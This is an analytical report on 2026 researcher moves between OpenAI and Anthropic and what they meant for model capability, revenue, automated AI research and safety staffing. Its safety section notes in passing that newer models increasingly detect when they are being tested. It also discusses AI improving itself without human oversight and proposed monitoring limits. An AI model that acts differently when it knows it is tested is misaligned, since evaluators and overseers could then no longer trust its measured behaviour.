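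His knowledge of failed approaches may have stayed useful for longer. An approach that failed in 2023 for a fundamental reason would probably fail again, but one that failed for lack of computing power or good data might now succeed. Someone who remembered only the failure could steer Anthropic away from a good idea. Karpathy had warned in March that an outsider's judgement begins to drift.

Karpathy also brought experience that OpenAI had no claim to, from running AI at Tesla and from the experiment he did on his own in March with a coding agent. His fame may help Anthropic recruit, including among people who learned AI from his videos. Anthropic is unlikely to have hired him for inside information, because it already employed people with much more recent knowledge of OpenAI, including Schwarzer and Andrea Vallone.

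## What the moves have done to competition among the labs

By December 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue and market value, while the two companies' best models were about equally capable. People had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for years by then. The companies' finances are consistent with the moves having strengthened Anthropic and weakened OpenAI, but their models' capabilities support that conclusion much less.

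### Models, revenue and market value

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals a little under a month of progress.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's best model | OpenAI's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5, 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 160 |
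| Before Fable 5.2's release | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 |
| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about the same |

Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead since June 2024, ProPakistani reported. GPT-6 Astra then overtook it with a record score in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Neither lead means much, because Epoch's margin of error for earlier record-holders was about 1.5 points either way. In November, Fable 5.2 set a new record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it eight days later.

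Other tests differ on which of the two November models is better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2. But *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, points out that Fable led only at its maximum setting and that the models tied one setting lower. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and biology, but found it bad at software engineering.

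OpenAI says Astra beat Fable on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

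The difference is clearer in revenue. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and that its growth might therefore slow. Its growth did slow, but Anthropic still pulled ahead. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not, which exaggerates the gap. OpenAI also lost far more, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion against Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million.

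Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, about twice OpenAI's last reported valuation of $852 billion. The comparison is loose because investors set OpenAI's valuation months earlier in a private sale. Still, investors had valued the two companies about equally in May.

### Did the recruits cause Anthropic's success?

Karpathy had been at Anthropic for three weeks when Artificial Analysis published its evaluation of Fable 5 on 9 June. Training and testing a large model takes months, so he could have contributed very little to Fable 5. Max Schwarzer, who arrived in March, might have helped with the last stages.

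Anthropic's models had also begun to improve faster before either man joined. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that each company's rate of improvement had roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that both speed-ups might have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, less famous recruits could have brought the method to Anthropic, or Anthropic could have worked it out itself after seeing from OpenAI's products that it was worth pursuing. Schwarzer led post-training for OpenAI's first reasoning models, but he moved several months after Anthropic's speed-up began, too late to have started it.

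METR studied Anthropic's speed-up with access to internal data and favoured a different explanation. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and estimated that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). That would leave about a fifth for new staff, extra chips and everything else. However, the estimate is very uncertain. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. The effects of people and tools are also hard to separate, since researchers build the tools and decide what to do with them.

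Anthropic's products and finances changed at the same time as its staff. Claude Code brought in a large share of the new revenue, and its head of product, Cat Wu, had not come from OpenAI. Revenue pays for chips and researchers, so a company that sells well will usually acquire more of both. If its models then improve, outsiders can't tell how much the chips contributed and how much the researchers did.

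A lab's success also attracts recruits. Some of the people who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2026, ahead of its expected stock market listing, came because of its success and had no part in causing it.

The order of events gives the hiring explanation a little support. When SignalFire reported its 8-to-1 ratio in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on Epoch's index. The engineers SignalFire counted had moved more than a year before Anthropic regained the lead with Fable 5, so they had time to contribute to the improvement, though only Anthropic's own records could show whether they did.

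### OpenAI after the departures

OpenAI's research sped up in 2026 by one of the best measures, the pre-training results of its models, which suggests that the departures did not seriously damage the company. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these results for models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. A model is given a text that was not in its training data and estimates the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so better predictions give a lower number. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. With natural logarithms, that is the same uncertainty as a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens (*e*<sup>0.91</sup> ≈ 2.5). For a model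 that scored about 0.76 in 2026, the equivalent is about 2.1 tokens.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. At the new pace, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did at the old one. (Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI for METR, contributed to this analysis.)

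OpenAI credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. Part of the fall would then be catching up. Some of the research may also have come from people who have since left, such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at OpenAI until about May. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

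Even a perfect measure of pre-training would not show the effect of losing someone like Schwarzer, who worked on post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses of about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, which takes the scores from an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Nearly all of that gain came after pre-training, on models whose post-training Schwarzer had led.

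There are some signs that OpenAI's post-training was weaker by November. Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, said that nobody on its 30-person team loved GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi rated the model very high on intelligence but very low on wisdom, because it often misunderstood what users wanted. Sam Altman said OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Post-training largely determines this kind of behaviour, so the departures may have hurt the model. But other users praised it, and OpenAI may just have put solving difficult problems ahead of making the model pleasant to use.

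Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open math questions for more than a year, and that the model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing "groundbreaking results". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) describes one of these results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate solutions to certain hard problems, and specialists had worked on it for years. Later that month an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast any program could solve a central problem in logic. Anthropic also posted a refutation, so this result is better evidence that the two labs were level than that OpenAI was ahead.

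OpenAI therefore fell behind commercially while its research sped up. It might have done even better with the people it lost, but it would not have produced these results if it had lost its ability to compete.

### The bets that Benzinga cited

When Karpathy moved in May, Benzinga also cited prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet implies a probability. In one market, people bet on which company would have the best model at the end of June, and in another, on whether Anthropic or OpenAI would go public first.

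Anthropic was in a strong position on the first question at the end of June. Its model Fable 5 ranked first on 20 June in the Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, according to Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). It also led Epoch's index that month. Karpathy probably had little to do with these results, since he had joined so recently.

Anthropic listed on 19 November while OpenAI was still private, which settles the bet in Anthropic's favour under the rules in Struct's *Will Anthropic or OpenAI IPO first?* FutureSearch had called Anthropic's lead "commanding" after Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October.

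Traders were much less sure of the timing earlier in the year. In early June, traders on the exchange Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would list by the end of September at about 59%, while those on Polymarket put it at 39%, according to Dune. Both figures later fell. The 20-point gap suggests that neither price was very reliable. A company's listing date also depends far more on its finances and lawyers than on who runs its experiments, so this bet was a poor test of the effects of Karpathy's move.

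### Three accounts of what hiring does

Axios wrote that one or two key hires can lead to more hires, and that a major departure can lead to more defections. Schwarzer followed trusted colleagues to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold researchers followed John Jumper there. If this effect were strong and nothing opposed it, the gap between the companies should keep growing.

In 2026 the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not grow. OpenAI also hired Noam Shazeer, which may well attract other researchers who want to work with him. Anthropic can lose people the same way. Wu and two colleagues left the Claude Code team within about ten days, and other members who trusted them may now be easier to recruit. Personal ties probably explain researchers' moves better than they explain which company wins.

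In another account, researchers moving between labs keeps the labs evenly matched because people take their tacit knowledge with them. If a lab pulls ahead, its staff become more valuable to competitors, some accept offers, and the lab's lead shrinks.

The results of 2026 fit this account better. Google DeepMind lost some of its most famous researchers in the summer, yet in November its Gemini 4 Carbon led a test of business tasks with 53.9%, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Microsoft also ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, where it scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year. Microsoft is not a typical competitor because it is a long-standing partner of OpenAI, but the comparison is unusually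 direct because both models divide text into tokens in the same way.

Labs could also keep pace with each other without exchanging staff. They buy similar chips, read the same papers and can study each other's products. Showing that staff moves close gaps would require a case in which a lab caught up on a particular technique soon after hiring someone who knew it. The clearest case that can be dated from public information is Anthropic's adoption of reasoning models, which sped up before the company's best-known recruit arrived.

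The remaining account is that individuals matter less as AI does more of the research. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work.

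OpenAI gave more detail in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents completed without any help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A lab that loses someone who monitored training runs can now use software to do much of that person's work, but it can't yet do this for an engineer who wrote serving code.

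These are the company's own figures. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's September success charts left out uncertain outcomes and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also obtained more computing power, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used OpenAI's data to argue that the length of real research tasks that agents can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. It used little data from Anthropic because Anthropic had published less.

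People still had an advantage in a METR experiment from earlier in the year. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the task of a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Volunteers' work cost about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and that some agents made no real progress. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable but many unoriginal. Newer models would probably do better.

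Automation can also make some individuals matter more. As a made-up example, suppose 20% of one researcher's ideas work and 10% of another's do. If each can test ten ideas a month, the first finds one more improvement than the second. If agents let each test 30, the first finds three more. The first researcher's better judgement is then three times as valuable to the lab, even though it hasn't improved.

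OpenAI already spends heavily to support each researcher's judgement. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, a rate of about $600,000 per working year. Karpathy's job at Anthropic is to direct automated research, which depends on the same kind of judgement.

The argument fails once agents choose ideas as well as the best researchers do. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on TasteVal, a test of judgement about experiments, but that the test has serious problems. For now, automation seems to make the number of researchers at a lab matter less and who directs them matter more. The ratio of engineers hired to engineers lost may therefore become a worse guide to a lab's strength.

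### Safety staff and the race

Jan Leike, Andrea Vallone and several of their former colleagues now all work on alignment at Anthropic. This probably helps their research, since they can share methods, test them on the same models and check each other's reasoning. Leike can also argue for the group's share of computing power, which he struggled to get for his team at OpenAI.

OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people, however, and those products need safety experts too. If Leike's group publishes a better way of supervising models, OpenAI can copy it, but that doesn't replace a respected employee who objects in a meeting before a release. When such an employee leaves, colleagues who share the same doubts lose an ally inside the company. Expertise also moves the other way, as when Dylan Scandinaro went to OpenAI to run preparedness, but OpenAI lost several senior safety staff in the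 following months.

The models do not clearly show the effects of this imbalance. On the alignment tasks in GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, largely because Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. thezvi nevertheless considered Astra "pretty misaligned" and thought the result reflected badly on the test. On Anthropic's automated measure, where a lower score is better, Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19. Kaplan cautioned that newer models are more likely to detect when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to trust.

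Schwarzer and Karpathy may have affected safety differently, because both went to Anthropic to make models more capable. Schwarzer was already doing this at OpenAI, so at first his move only changed which company benefited. But OpenAI presumably wanted to replace him, and if it hired someone from outside the frontier labs, the number of people working on capabilities rose. Karpathy had been working on education, so his move increased that number directly.

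Karpathy's subject is also one of the most sensitive. Pachocki singled out AI's contribution to pre-training research as a possible "step change". He thought it could bring many rapid advances as soon as 2027, and expected work on alignment and monitoring to be too slow to keep up. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic hired Karpathy to automate pre-training research, and OpenAI reportedly hired Lilian Weng for something similar. Both companies can say that their researchers stay in charge, but they also give each other a reason to hurry.

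Both companies have responded to the general worry about a race. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in monitoring AI. Altman said he hoped the field would adopt common limits. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but thought loss alone would make a poor limit, because developers could manipulate it and would shift effort to reinforcement learning. He preferred a combination of tests of finished models, outside auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

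Kaplan's objection also applies to hiring. If labs accepted a limit on pre-training alone, they would look for gains in post-training and compete harder for people like Schwarzer. Outside auditing would let safety researchers examine OpenAI's models without working there, so it would matter less that so many of them had chosen Anthropic.
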